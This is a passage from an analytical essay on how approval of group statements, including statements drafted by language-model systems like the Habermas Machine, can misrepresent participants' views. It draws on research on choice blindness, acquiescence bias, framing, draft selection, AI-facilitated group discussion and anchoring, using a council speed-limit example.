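### Misremembering the original answer

Accepting an alteration can also change what people remember, so a convener may not get round the problem by asking residents what they thought at the time. Stille, Norin and Sikström (2017), in *Self-delivered misinformation*, showed 54 people a film of a kidnapping and had them rate statements about it, such as whether the older man wore glasses. They altered three of each person's answers, discussed them with the person, and then gave out a second questionnaire about the film.

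Participants corrected 61% of the alterations. When they accepted an alteration, their answer on the second questionnaire changed in its direction 68% of the time, compared with 19% of untouched answers that changed at all. When they corrected an alteration, 64% of their new marks were closer to it than their original marks had been. Only 17% of the new marks matched the originals exactly.

These people took the second questionnaire in the same session, so some may have been repeating what they had just said. The count is also loose, because it includes changes from "no" to "don't know". Participants were also recalling a film rather than their own opinions. Even so, a council would do better to check what residents wrote in May than to ask them in July what they had thought.

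Some participants kept their memory of the film and reinterpreted the statement instead. One statement was that the older man "jumps into the car and drives away". A participant whose answer had been altered so that it no longer showed disagreement explained that the man jumps in but isn't the one driving. A resident could do the same with "support", deciding it must mean she can live with the limit. Her opinion would stay the same, but her approval would still mislead the council about it.

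### Inferring one's opinion from one's answers

Strandberg and colleagues explain the shifts by self-perception, an idea from the psychologist Daryl Bem. On this account, people often infer their own attitudes much as they infer other people's, from what they have said and done. A participant who sees her mark on the "agree" side concludes, probably without being aware of it, that she must agree, because otherwise she made a large mistake on a simple form.

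When a participant rates the issue again, she has two records of her opinion, a trace of her original view and the altered answer. If she weighs them equally, she should end up about halfway between them. The original answers averaged about 25 points from the midpoint, and the tablet put the altered ones about as far away on the other side. With equal weighting, the average shift would be around 25 points, close to the observed shifts of 20 and 30. The researchers call this fit tentative because they did not design the experiments to test it.

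Giving reasons adds to the evidence, since a participant who hears herself argue for state-run schools has more grounds for thinking that she favours them. It may also change attitudes by making people think harder about the arguments or by committing them in front of a listener, and the experiments can't separate these explanations. In Scientific American's *How Political Opinions Change*, Philip Pärnamets, a co-author of the 2018 study, and Jay Van Bavel suggest that people normally defend their opinions against criticism, but have no reason to resist a view they take to be their own, so they consider its merits fairly.

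### Cognitive dissonance

A better-known theory also predicts that people will change their attitudes to match what they have said. *A General Model of Dissonance Reduction* summarises Leon Festinger's proposal that people feel discomfort when their thoughts conflict, as when someone who objects to the meat industry eats pork chops at a family dinner, and try to remove the conflict. *When numbers fail* describes an experiment in which Festinger and Carlsmith paid people either $1 or $20 to tell another student that some very dull tasks were enjoyable. Those paid $1 later rated the tasks as more enjoyable. Unlike $20, $1 was not reason enough to say something untrue, so the people paid less reduced the conflict by changing their minds.

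Dissonance requires a conflict that the person can feel. Festinger and Carlsmith's participants knew that the tasks had bored them, but someone who mistakes an altered answer for her own notices no conflict. The theory better fits people who notice the alteration, keep quiet and defend the altered answer, since they are arguing for a view they know they don't hold.

Evidence for cognitive dissonance theory has also weakened. In the induced-compliance experiment, people write an essay against their own view, and researchers vary how free they feel to refuse. The theory predicts more attitude change in those who feel free. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment in many laboratories and found no significant difference between the two groups, but people who wrote against their own view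 changed their attitudes more than people who wrote a neutral essay. The dispute continues, and a commentary, *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, turns to evidence from outside the laboratory, such as studies of military conscription and fraternity hazing.

Self-perception theory also predicts that choice matters, because people can infer more about their own views from an essay they wrote freely than from one they wrote under orders. The replication therefore doesn't show that self-perception is the right explanation. But the contrast between the two kinds of essay suggests that arguing for a position can move people towards it, whether or not they feel free to refuse. If so, a convener should not assume that a member's opinion will stay the same because she knows she is defending a sentence she would not have written.

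### How far a later survey can be trusted

Strandberg and colleagues' 2018 results allow a rough estimate of how well a follow-up survey can show whether an accepted text matches people's original views. Minutes later, about 88% of unaltered answers were still on the side people had originally chosen, and about 70% of accepted alterations had led people to the altered side. A survey answer that agrees with the text therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3 (0.88/0.70), so a survey at the end of the meeting would provide almost no evidence. After a week the figures were about 86% and 44%, a ratio of nearly 2, so the survey becomes better evidence as the shift fades, though still modest.

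These ratios are for complete reversals, whereas "would accept" and "support" are both on the favourable side of the scale. A survey question about whether residents favour the limit would therefore get the same answer whichever sentence matched their view. To detect the difference, the survey would need a question about the missing condition, for example whether the limit should stay if the council never reviews it.

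It is unclear how much of this applies to group statements. The participants were mostly young people at one Swedish university, the longest follow-up was about a week, and the researchers measured what people said rather than what they did. They also cite a study of faces in which the shift had disappeared after a week. Above all, participants saw the altered answer as their own, whereas a resident who approves a sentence beginning "Most of us" has less reason to infer that the view was hers.

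A council can rely less on these guesses by surveying some residents, chosen at random, before they see the draft, so that approving it can't have influenced their answers. If the other residents are clearly more favourable after signing off, the council will know that the process changed opinions, but not whether the draft's wording or the neighbours' arguments did so.

### Explaining a statement in public

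Conveners often ask a few members to present a group statement to the council or the local press. Suppose the resident who would accept the 20 mph limit if it is reviewed agrees to speak. She explains why most of her neighbours support the limit. She talks about the children who cross the road every morning, a true point that she cares about, but she doesn't mention the review because the statement doesn't include it as a condition.

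She has now heard herself argue for the limit without any condition. In the 2018 experiments, people who accepted an alteration moved about ten points further if they had given reasons. They gave those reasons to one researcher, speaking for about a minute and a half on average. An audience of neighbours could strengthen the effect by making it harder for her to go back on what she said. Strandberg and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it. If a journalist asks her a week later whether she supports the limit, she may well sincerely say yes.

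Residents' reasons would be more useful if the convener asked for them before sign-off, in private, and made the text easy to change. Some residents would find the error while trying to explain it. The convener could also show each resident the opinion she originally wrote and ask her to explain it. She would then be giving reasons for her own view, including the review, and any strengthening effect would favour that view.

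## Acquiescence, or agreeing with whatever is stated

Choice blindness and covert detection both begin with a text that differs from what a person thinks, but acquiescence can produce approval even when the text matches. A resident who acquiesces would approve the sentence about accepting a 20 mph limit, the altered version about supporting it, and perhaps even a sentence opposing it.

Real agreement depends on content, so a resident who agrees that the council should lower the limit will disagree that it should leave the limit alone. People may acquiesce out of politeness, tiredness or deference to whoever wrote the statement. Inattention is a broader problem, because someone who pays no attention may instead tick boxes at random, which adds noise to a survey without biasing it towards "agree".

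### A statement and its reverse

A single "agree" looks the same whatever caused it, so researchers ask about a statement and its reverse. Suppose the council asks each of its 40 residents whether they agree with these two statements, several questions apart:

> The council should lower the speed limit near schools to 20 mph.

> The council should keep the speed limit near schools as it is.

| | Agree with keeping it | Disagree with keeping it | Total |
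|---|---|---|---|
| Agree with lowering it | 10 | 18 | 28 |
| Disagree with lowering it | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Total | 20 | 20 | 40 |

The council would have reported 70% support for lowering the limit (28 of 40 residents) if it had asked only about lowering it, but 50% if it had asked only about keeping it, because 20 residents disagreed with keeping it. Ten residents agreed with both statements, while only two disagreed with both.

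Hill and Roberts (2023), in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, offer a simple correction. They assume that acquiescence adds the same amount, d, to agreement with either version:

support measured by the statement = real support + d

support measured by its reverse = real support − d

Real support is then the average of the two figures, here 60%, and d is half the gap between them, here 10 points.

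Some of the ten residents may have meant both answers. A resident who would rather leave the road as it is but would accept a lower limit might sincerely agree with both statements. This is less likely when the two statements are exact opposites.

Researchers often show each person only one version, chosen at random, and compare the two halves of the sample. This split-ballot design stops people from noticing the contradiction but needs large groups. With 20 residents in each half, chance alone would typically shift the gap by about 15 points, so the council could not detect a bias of ordinary size.

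### The classic split-ballot surveys

Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser published the best-known experiments of this kind in 1981. *Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) describes one about who is to blame for crime in the United States. Of the people who read that individuals are more to blame than social conditions, 59.6% agreed. Of those who read that social conditions are more to blame than individuals, 43.2% disagreed. The wording alone determined whether blaming individuals appeared to be the majority view.

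The 16-point gap is probably an underestimate. Anyone who blames individuals and social conditions equally should disagree with both statements, which would make the second figure higher than the first.

Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, reviews many studies of acquiescence. Across ten of them, an average of 52% of people agreed with a statement and 42% disagreed with its opposite. In seven studies that gave both statements to the same people, 22% agreed with both and 10% disagreed with both. Even when there was no question, people asked to guess which answer an experimenter had in mind guessed "agree" much more often than "disagree".

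### Satisficing

Krosnick explains these results as satisficing, which means settling for an answer that is good enough to move on. To answer a question properly, people have to understand it, search their memory, form a judgement and choose the option that fits. They are more likely to satisfice when the question is hard, when they find this kind of thinking difficult, or when they have little motivation.

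In the weak form of satisficing, a respondent goes through all the steps of answering, but carelessly. People tend to look for reasons to agree before they look for reasons to disagree, so someone who tires halfway has thought only of reasons to agree. In the strong form, the respondent doesn't search her memory or form a judgement at all, and picks "agree" because it seems reasonable and polite.

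Psychologists have more often attributed acquiescence to an agreeable personality, and sociologists to deference towards researchers of higher status. Krosnick finds some support for a lasting disposition, since the tendency to acquiesce correlates at about 0.75 over one month, though only 0.35 over four years. As many studies fail to support the deference account as support it. Satisficing explains more of the results, including that people acquiesce more when questions are difficult, when they are tired, and when they are interviewed by telephone rather than face to face.

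However, people do not acquiesce more when a topic matters less to them or when they are less confident of their opinion. A convener therefore can't assume that residents who care about the road won't acquiesce.

### Conspiracy beliefs and political falsehoods

Hill and Roberts ran six surveys in the United States and China that asked whether people believe false or conspiratorial claims. They asked each of the 53 questions in its original form and in reverse. On 52 of them, more people endorsed the claim when that meant agreeing with the statement than when it meant disagreeing with the reversed one.

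The gap was often large:

- 64% agreed that the FBI director had alerted Congress to new emails on Hillary Clinton's server just before the 2016 election, but only 22% rejected the statement that he had not.
- 80% agreed that presidential candidates should accept a narrow defeat, but only 52% disagreed that they need not.
- 24% agreed that regular people sometimes need to be a little violent to make sure votes are counted correctly, but only 12% disagreed that they do not need to be.

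Paying people for correct answers did not remove acquiescence bias. For rare beliefs, the bias can account for most of the apparent support, because even a small share of people who agree with anything can outnumber those who hold the belief.

The bias was larger in China, but the difference may have little to do with culture, because many of the claims were about American politics and Chinese participants may never have heard of them. Within the United States, very conservative and very liberal people acquiesced more than others. In an interview with IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, the researchers said they did not fully understand this, since people with strong ideologies might be expected to have the most settled beliefs.

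Hill and Roberts first reported that less educated people acquiesced more, as survey researchers had since the 1960s. But the survey company had recorded the education of 14 participants as −3105, a code for "none of the above", and the analysis treated the code as an actual level of education. After correcting the error, Hill and Roberts (2025) found that more educated people acquiesced more. Their main results did not change.

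### A smaller estimate

Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein, who had found the error, suspected that the new result on education was also false. In August 2025, they repeated the experiment with 2,193 people on the original survey platform and 3,036 from a panel known for better answers (*Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, 2026).

| Survey | Average gap between the two versions |
|---|---|
| Original, 2020 | 14.7 points |
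| Same platform, 2025 | 11.7 points |
| Better panel, 2025 | 4.9 points |

On the original platform, people who claimed a postgraduate degree again acquiesced most, but in the better panel education made no difference. Cruz and colleagues conclude that the pattern came from careless and dishonest participants, some of whom had probably invented their degrees. A weaker version of the pattern remained even among people on the original platform who passed every attention check.

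This is the best recent evidence that the bias can be modest, and it suggests that much of the larger figure comes from respondents who put in little effort. Still, a 5-point gap remained among fairly conscientious respondents answering one-sentence questions.

Older face-to-face surveys did find a link with education. Schuman and Scott (1988), in *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments*, compared two ways of asking Americans whether men are better suited emotionally for politics than women. In 1974, 47.0% agreed with the statement, but only 33.1% chose that answer when the question also offered "equally suited" and "women are better suited". The figures were 56.6% and 33.3% among people who had not finished high school, and 38.7% and 28.1% among those with some college education. Some of the difference may come from naming the other options rather than from acquiescence.

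By 1982 the figures for both versions had fallen by about nine points, to 37.7% and 24.4%. A constant bias cancels out when a researcher compares two answers to the same kind of question. A convener can therefore be more confident that approval rose between the first draft and the second than that either figure shows how many people agree.

### Why a sign-off question invites agreement

A typical sign-off question, "Do you agree that this statement reflects your view?", has the form most exposed to acquiescence, because the convener supplies a claim and the easiest answer is to accept it. Most of the conditions that encourage satisficing are also present. The text may contain a dozen claims, which makes it hard to judge, and the question comes at the end of the process, when people are tired. A council also has the kind of standing that sociologists think leads people to defer, and residents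 may feel that refusing is rude to the neighbours whose views went into the draft.

Disagreement is also harder to express. Saris, Krosnick and Shaeffer point out in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Construct-Specific Response Options* (2005) that a person can reject a statement for opposite reasons. Someone who disagrees with "I like my wife" may mean that he loves her. A resident who disagrees with "Most of us support a 20 mph limit" may think the sentence is too strong or too weak, or that it leaves out the review. If she can't say which, it is simpler to agree.

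Saris and colleagues compared agree/disagree questions with questions whose answers name points on the scale being measured, such as "never", "rarely" and "often". In two Dutch surveys, the agree/disagree answers were less reliable. The council could use the second kind of question by asking residents whether they would oppose the limit, accept it only with a review, or support it with or without one. The answers would not depend on residents' willingness to say yes, and they would distinguish residents whom the altered sentence groups together.

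### Choosing between two statements

Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* recommends asking people to choose between alternative statements instead of asking whether they agree with one. Cruz and colleagues give similar advice, citing an American election survey that shows both versions of a claim, asks which is more likely to be true, and then asks how confident the person is. People who tend to agree with any statement can't simply agree when they have to choose between two opposed ones.

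Asking people to choose between two statements introduces its own bias. Krosnick reports that people reading a list tend to choose options near the top, while people listening to one tend to choose those near the end. Showing the two statements in random order spreads this effect evenly between them. A careless person's choice still isn't meaningful, but it no longer automatically counts as approval.

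The Habermas Machine's protocol already includes some protection against acquiescence, because members rank the statements as well as rating them, and a habit of saying yes can't put one statement above another. The council could similarly ask residents whether "would accept if it is reviewed" or "support, to be reviewed" is closer to their view, but only if it already suspected that this wording mattered.

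### A baseline for approval

A convener who has only an approval rate should compare it with the approval that the same people would give a statement of opposite content. This baseline is the denominator of the likelihood ratio for the largest possible error, a draft on the wrong side of the question. Detecting a smaller error, such as "support" in place of "accept", would need a different baseline.

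Suppose every resident answers yes or no, and 70% approve the draft. The 30% who reject it would presumably approve its opposite, and so would anyone who approves whatever the council sends. If that second group is 5% of all residents, the baseline (the share who would approve the opposite) is 35%, and the likelihood ratio is 2 (0.70/0.35). If 95% approve the draft, the same 5% gives a baseline of 10% and a ratio of 9.5 (0.95/0.10).

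The table repeats the calculation for gaps of different sizes. None of these gaps comes from a group statement, so they show a plausible range rather than an estimate for sign-off.

| Gap between a statement and its reverse | Baseline and ratio at 70% approval | Baseline and ratio at 95% approval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points (Cruz and colleagues' better panel) | 35%, ratio 2.0 | 10%, ratio 9.5 |
| 10 points (Krosnick's average) | 40%, ratio 1.8 | 15%, ratio 6.3 |
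| 15 points (Hill and Roberts's 2020 election questions) | 45%, ratio 1.6 | 20%, ratio 4.8 |
| 42 points (the FBI question) | 72%, ratio 1.0 | 47%, ratio 2.0 |

With a bias of 5 to 15 points, 95% approval is good evidence that the draft does not state the opposite of what residents think, but 70% is weak evidence. Hill and Roberts's correction would lower 70% to between 62.5% and 67.5%, still a majority. With a gap as large as the one on the FBI question, the corrected figure would be 49%.

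These calculations assume that acquiescence is no more common where approval is higher. This could easily be wrong, because a tired group that trusts the council will approve more drafts, both good and bad. If 60% of such a group would also approve the opposite statement, 95% approval has a ratio of about 1.6, less than the 2.0 for 70% approval from a more careful group. A council with 95% approval should therefore find out how readily its residents reject a draft.

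An opposite statement is easier to judge if it is written without "not". Saris and colleagues found that agree/disagree questions containing "not" were even less reliable than the others. They cite an experiment in which people judging whether statements about numbers were true made errors on 35% of those with "not" and 2% of those without. The council could therefore write "Most of us oppose a 20 mph limit near schools" instead of "Most of us would not accept a 20 mph limit near schools." It would have to reverse a long draft one claim at a time, because residents might agree with the sentence about the limit but reject the one about cameras.

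The size of the gap also depends on who answers. Residents who gave up an evening to discuss the road are probably more like the better panel than like people who click through surveys for money, so the smaller gaps are a reasonable guess for them. A convener who buys a sample from a cheap online platform can expect the larger ones.

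## How the wording of a group statement changes who endorses it

Most residents' approval of a council's draft statement depends partly on how it is worded, though a resident who agrees with everything will approve any draft. Psychologists call it a framing effect when people respond differently to different descriptions of the same matter.

The mildest kind of rewording gives the same facts in different words:

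> Most of us think the council should not allow driving above 20 mph near schools.

> Most of us think the council should forbid driving above 20 mph near schools.

A drafter can also change the emphasis, by moving a true point to the front or giving it more room. A statement that opens with the children crossing every morning and closes with the worry about Mill Lane leaves a different impression from one that makes the same points in reverse order. Or the drafter can change the claim, for example by replacing "would accept" with "support". A statement becomes unfaithful only when its claim changes, which includes shifting the emphasis so far that a view is dropped. Any of these changes can affect the approval rate, so a draft with higher approval is not necessarily more faithful.

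### Forbidding and not allowing

In a classic 1941 study, Donald Rugg asked one group whether the government should allow public speeches against democracy and another whether it should forbid them. Not allowing a speech means forbidding it, so the two questions were equivalent. According to *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion*, 75% opposed the speeches when asked about allowing them, but only 54% when asked about forbidding them. Most people in both groups opposed the speeches, but if opposition had been 15 points lower in each, the "allow" wording would still have produced a majority against them (60%) and the "forbid" wording would not (39%).

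Replications have given mixed results. Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh (2013), in *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions*, report that the size and even the direction of the effect vary between questions and studies. They also summarise a meta-analysis by Holleman, which found that people are generally more likely to answer "no" to "forbid" than "yes" to "allow". The effect is large on average, but it varies so much that some experiments will find the opposite.

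People tend to answer "no" with either of these two verbs, which is the reverse of acquiescence. For most other pairs of opposites, researchers more often find a lean towards agreement. A convener therefore can't correct for wording by subtracting a fixed number of points from the approval rate.

*The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* explains the asymmetry by how people turn attitudes into answers. People hold similar views whether they are asked about forbidding or allowing, but they express them differently. Someone mildly against the speeches can answer "no" to both questions because she doesn't want the government to allow them but finds a ban too harsh. On this account, neither question is wrong. Likewise, a council could get noticeably different approval rates from the two sentences about driving above 20 mph, and neither rate would be the true one. Presumably, the residents with mild views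 would be the ones to change their answers.

The wording of the sign-off question can matter too. Kamoen and colleagues ran twelve experiments in which Dutch speakers read a text, such as an epilepsy charity's magazine, and then rated it. Some rated whether it was personal, for example, others whether it was impersonal, and others placed it on a scale between the two. For five of the thirteen pairs of opposites, people rated the text more favourably when the question used the negative word. When asked how impersonal the text was, for instance, they rated it as more personal by 0.59 points on a scale of about seven. The other eight pairs showed no consistent effect. A council that asks whether a draft is "unfair" might hear fewer complaints than one that asks whether it is "fair", though the experiments did not include that pair.

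The wording of a question can also affect how people weigh arguments before anyone drafts a statement. *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* reports three experiments with 655 participants, who read arguments for and against genetically modified crops, euthanasia or barbecues in public places. People considering whether to forbid something judged the arguments more evenly, and moved further from their original opinion, than people considering whether to allow it. The researchers suggest that "forbid" makes people more wary, so they rely less on their existing opinions. If so, the convener's choice of question can influence the opinions that the statement later summarises.

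A related effect, attribute framing, occurs when describing one feature of something positively or negatively changes how people judge it. "Nine in ten drivers keep to the present limit near the school" and "One in ten drivers breaks the present limit near the school" report the same fact, but the first sounds like a reason to leave the road as it is. The usual explanation is that positive descriptions call up favourable associations and negative descriptions call up unfavourable ones. The task can have a similar effect, since people asked to choose one of two options pay more attention to their good points, while people asked to reject one pay more attention to the bad points. A button marked "approve" may therefore lead residents to look for what they like in a draft.

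### Saying less to please more people

A drafter who wants more approval can also make the claim weaker or vaguer. Suppose the council's machine offers this sentence:

> Most of us want a reasonable speed limit that protects children near schools.

Hardly anyone could refuse to endorse a statement calling for a "reasonable" speed limit, because a resident who wants a lower limit takes the word to mean 20 mph and a resident who opposes any change takes it to mean the present limit. "Balanced", in a sentence about speed cameras, also lets each reader decide what the balance is. "Protects" makes disagreement sound like indifference to children.

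Logic partly explains why vague statements gain approval. If one statement follows from another, everyone who accepts the stronger one should also accept the weaker one, along with some people who reject the stronger one. For example, a resident who wants a 20 mph limit near schools and a neighbour who wants to keep the present limit both want some limit there. As long as people answer consistently, removing content from a statement can't lower its approval rate and usually raises it.

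But the council can't learn from this approval which limit the residents want, because all 40 would approve the sentence about a reasonable limit even if every one of them wanted to keep the present limit. The sentence is true of the group but, like Zaghouani's draft about "inclusive design", it leaves out what people had asked for.

### Choosing the draft that wins

A human drafter usually writes one or two versions of a group statement, but a language model can write hundreds, and the system can keep the one predicted to win the most approval. Selecting this way can favor a popular draft that misrepresents the group's views over a faithful one, even if nobody intends to mislead.

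The speed-limit example shows how this happens. Suppose that 8 of the 40 residents are keen on a 20 mph limit, 24 would accept it if the council reviews it after a year, and 8 oppose it. The system has three candidate sentences:

> Most of us would accept a 20 mph limit near schools if it is reviewed after a year.

> Most of us support a 20 mph limit near schools, to be reviewed after a year.

> Most of us want a reasonable speed limit that protects children near schools.

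Suppose also that 14 of the 24 conditional residents don't notice the difference between "accept" and "support" and prefer the warmer sentence. The other 10 notice it and prefer the first sentence, but would not object to the second.

| Residents | Would approve | Order of preference |
|---|---|---|
| 8 keen | all three | support, accept, reasonable |
| 14 conditional, miss the difference | all three | support, accept, reasonable |
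| 10 conditional, see the difference | all three | accept, support, reasonable |
| 8 opposed | "reasonable" only | reasonable, accept, support |

If the system counts approvals, "reasonable" wins with 40, and the other two sentences tie on 32. If it holds a ranked election, "support" wins, because 22 residents prefer it to "accept" and 32 prefer it to "reasonable". Ranking therefore stops the emptiest sentence, "reasonable", from winning, but the faithful one, "accept", still loses. If three more residents saw the difference, "accept" would win the ranked election, because it would beat "support" by 21 to 19.

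The Habermas Machine uses ranked elections, and Tessler and colleagues chose a counting rule that keeps near-identical candidates from splitting the vote. This is sensible, since otherwise two good versions of one idea could both lose to a worse idea. But the rule also lets a slightly warmer copy of a faithful draft beat the original without weakening the original against a third statement.

The residents in the example cast their own votes, while the machine's first election uses rankings predicted by its reward model, which learned from earlier participants. If those participants overlooked small changes of meaning, as people did in the experiments on the semantic illusion, the model had little chance to learn that such changes matter. In their 2026 essay, Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to ensure that errors in the reward model do not subtly bias the output. They also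 report that the simulated election did more than any other part of the system to produce statements that groups strongly endorsed, so much of the machine's success comes from picking among drafts.

Picking can improve faithfulness as well. People do like a statement that takes in what they said, so a popular draft will often be a faithful one. How much of the gain goes to faithfulness depends on how the drafts differ. Suppose each draft's appeal is the sum of its faithfulness and the charm of its wording, that these are unrelated, and that both vary from draft to draft along a bell curve. The best of sixteen drafts will on average have an appeal about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The winner's average advantage in each quality, in standard deviations of that quality, is then

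faithfulness: 1.77 × f / √(f² + w²)

wording: 1.77 × w / √(f² + w²)

where f is how much the drafts vary in faithfulness and w is how much they vary in the charm of their wording. If they vary equally in both, the winner is 1.25 standard deviations better than average in each. If wording varies three times as much as faithfulness, the winner is 1.68 standard deviations more charming but only 0.56 more faithful. In the speed-limit example the two qualities pull in opposite directions, and selection then makes the result less faithful than a draft picked at random might be.

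### Steering a donation

Real groups can be steered in this way without noticing, at least when an AI system takes part in the conversation. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), groups of three people helped decide how to split a real donation of $7,200 among nine charities. In each of three rounds, participants privately divided a budget among three of the charities, discussed the split by text chat for five minutes, and divided the budget again. Groups that agreed more closely had more influence on the final donation.

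The first study, with 204 people, compared facilitators built on three commercial language models. The second, with 675 people, used one model and compared two styles of facilitator with groups that had no facilitator. One style summarised what people said, and the other followed a list of principles, such as asking for reasons when a group seemed to be agreeing too early.

Neither facilitator style significantly increased agreement, and there was little room for an increase because most groups already agreed closely by the end of their discussion. But participants preferred rounds with a facilitator, and the budget was divided differently in those rounds. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less of the budget with the principles facilitator than in rounds without a facilitator, and 3.8 points less with the summarising facilitator. Each round had three charities, so the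 average share was 33%, and a loss of 5.5 points is about a sixth of that.

In the transcripts, facilitators tended to restate the splits that participants had proposed, including unusual ones. This repetition may have made the unusual proposals seem more official, which could explain the result. A facilitator could report every proposal accurately and still shift the outcome by choosing which ones to repeat.

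Parisi and colleagues had not planned the comparison of charities before the experiment and describe it as exploratory. With nine charities and two facilitators, a difference had 18 chances to appear by luck. The result for the Global Fund for Women holds up fairly well, because its p-value was below 0.001 and a strict correction for 18 comparisons requires a p-value below about 0.003. The explanation from the transcripts is less certain, since nobody tested it by having facilitators repeat some proposals and not others.

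Parisi and colleagues also write that participants reported greater trust in the process under the conditions where the facilitators had most influence. This claim needs some caution because their main survey questions asked whether people were satisfied with the outcome, felt heard and thought the group had worked well, not whether they trusted the process. In the second study, average scores were the same with a facilitator as without one, or 0.1 points lower on a five-point scale.

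The stronger evidence comes from how people explained their preference. Participants who preferred a facilitator often said that it had included everybody, yet the balance of who spoke hardly changed. In this experiment, the people who cared most about where the money went were also the least likely to prefer having no facilitator, so a convener may not be able to rely on the most committed members to object to steering.

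### Views that summaries leave out

Drafting can also change the emphasis by giving some people's views less room than others'. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* tested 18 language models for this. The researchers had 4,500 people each write an opinion on a public question and rate a model-written summary of other people's opinions. They trained a smaller model on these ratings to predict, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well a summary would represent a given opinion, and used it to score the 18 models.

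The study collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives, and asked the writers whether their view differed from that of most Americans. All the models represented the views of people who said yes less well than those of the other writers. The gap reached 0.08 for tariffs and was about 0.02 for AI. When software picked out unusual opinions instead, the average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04, respectively. Randomly chosen groups of the same size differed by no more than 0.002, so the small size of the minority groups does not explain the gaps.

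These gaps look modest, but the best and worst of the 18 models differed by only 0.07 when their scores were averaged over all four qualities the researchers scored. A larger doubt is that the trained model measured the gaps, rather than the 4,500 raters. Its scores correlated with human ratings at only about 0.48, although general-purpose language models did much worse. If the scoring model is worse at matching unusual or hesitant opinions with a summary, its scores would show a gap even where a human reader would see none.

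The two ways of identifying a minority picked out almost entirely different people. Software flagged opinions with unusual content, such as one linking tariffs to conversations about race. People who thought of themselves as a minority often held quite common views but expressed them with less certainty, such as one person who wanted more data before judging the tariffs. The researchers think a model is more likely to overlook such tentative opinions. The residents who would accept a 20 mph limit under a condition also hold a tentative view, so if the researchers are right, a drafting model could leave out their condition even though they make up most of the group.

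Most members who approve a summary will not notice if it leaves out a minority opinion, because each can check whether her own opinion is there, and the majority will find theirs.

### Whether slanted statements changed people's minds

The best evidence that wording did no harm comes from Tessler and colleagues, who built the Habermas Machine and used it in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Opinion moved in a consistent direction on five of the nine questions. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%. The team asked whether slanted statements had caused these shifts.

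They reused the line between "yes" and "no" on which they had placed texts to measure the weight of minority views. For each group, they calculated the share of statements that lay further towards "agree" than the group's median opinion, then tested whether groups that saw more of these statements had more members who moved to that side. The estimate was positive but not statistically significant (0.11, standard error 0.07). A similar test in the earlier experiments, of whether statements leaning towards the majority drew people to the majority, gave 0.058 with the same standard error.

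The estimate is so imprecise that its lack of significance is only weak evidence of no effect. Read as proportions, 0.11 means that if all of a group's statements leaned towards "agree", 11 percentage points more of its members would move that way than if none did. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 25 points. The team wanted to explain shifts of 12 points on asylum and 15 on prisons, so slanted statements could have had no influence or enough to account for both shifts, though a very large effect is unlikely.

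Two features of the test could also have hidden an effect. A participant's position on the opinion line correlated at 0.64 with their own rating of the issue, a decent but imperfect match, and errors in measuring a cause usually make its effect look smaller. The test also counted a statement slightly warmer than the median opinion the same as one much warmer. In addition, the team did not vary the slant at random, so groups whose statements leaned one way may have differed in other respects.

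The team tested whether slanted statements changed people's minds, so even a precise result of no effect would not show whether people sign off on statements that misreport their views. A resident can approve a statement that says "support" while still thinking "accept, if they review it", in which case the statement misreports her view without changing it.

### Seeming impartial

In their abstract, Tessler and colleagues report that participants rated the machine's statements as more "unbiased" than those of human mediators. These ratings came from the 155 outside raters, who thought the machine's statements were less likely to express the writer's own opinion. That is a natural view of a mediator with no personal stake in the issues. But the same raters found the machine's summaries no fairer than the human ones, and a statement that seems unbiased can still leave out someone's view.

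Henrik Skaug Sætra, in CACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, worries that people who believe a machine is neutral will examine its statements less critically. He gives no experiment for this, but it fits Marchant and colleagues' finding that students were less likely to report a swapped photograph when they had no reason to doubt the researcher. If he is right, an impartial tone is a kind of framing, and the residents would have less reason than usual to ask why the machine had written "support".

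## Anchoring on a draft

A resident who reads the council's draft before forming her own view may end up with a view close to the draft. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, described this kind of effect in numerical estimates and called it anchoring.

In their best-known demonstration of anchoring, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune numbered 0 to 100. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group whose number was 10, and 45 in the group whose number was 65. A 55-point difference in the starting numbers therefore produced a 20-point difference in the estimates, or about 36% as much, even though participants had watched the wheel produce the number. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the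 effect.

People can also anchor on their own unfinished work. Tversky and Kahneman gave students five seconds to estimate either 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 or the same product written from 1 up to 8. The right answer is 40,320, but the median guess was 2,250 when the large numbers came first and 512 when the small numbers came first.

Anchoring replicates unusually well. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) retested 13 psychological findings with 6,344 people in 36 samples. The anchoring test used four general-knowledge questions from a 1995 study, such as how many babies are born in the United States each day. *Ok Google*, which reused the materials, reports that the anchor for that question was either 100 or 50,000. The anchors shifted answers in the expected direction on every question in all 36 samples. The gap between the high-anchor and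 low-anchor groups was 1.17 to 2.42 standard deviations, compared with 0.93 in the 1995 study, though the two designs differ too much for a close comparison.

When a researcher supplies a number instead of drawing it at random, a participant may reasonably take it as a hint. A council's draft is closer to this case, because it is some evidence of what the neighbours said. The hint seems to matter. Schley and Weingarten's *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combined 2,601 results and found an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations, which was still large after correcting for extensive publication bias. But the effect shrank or vanished when people merely happened to see a number. In a small experiment in *What Stimuli Are Necessary for Anchoring Effects to Occur?*, showing people a number without asking them to compare anything with it did not significantly change their estimates of the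 average Czech's weight. A member who has to say whether a draft reflects her view is making such a comparison.

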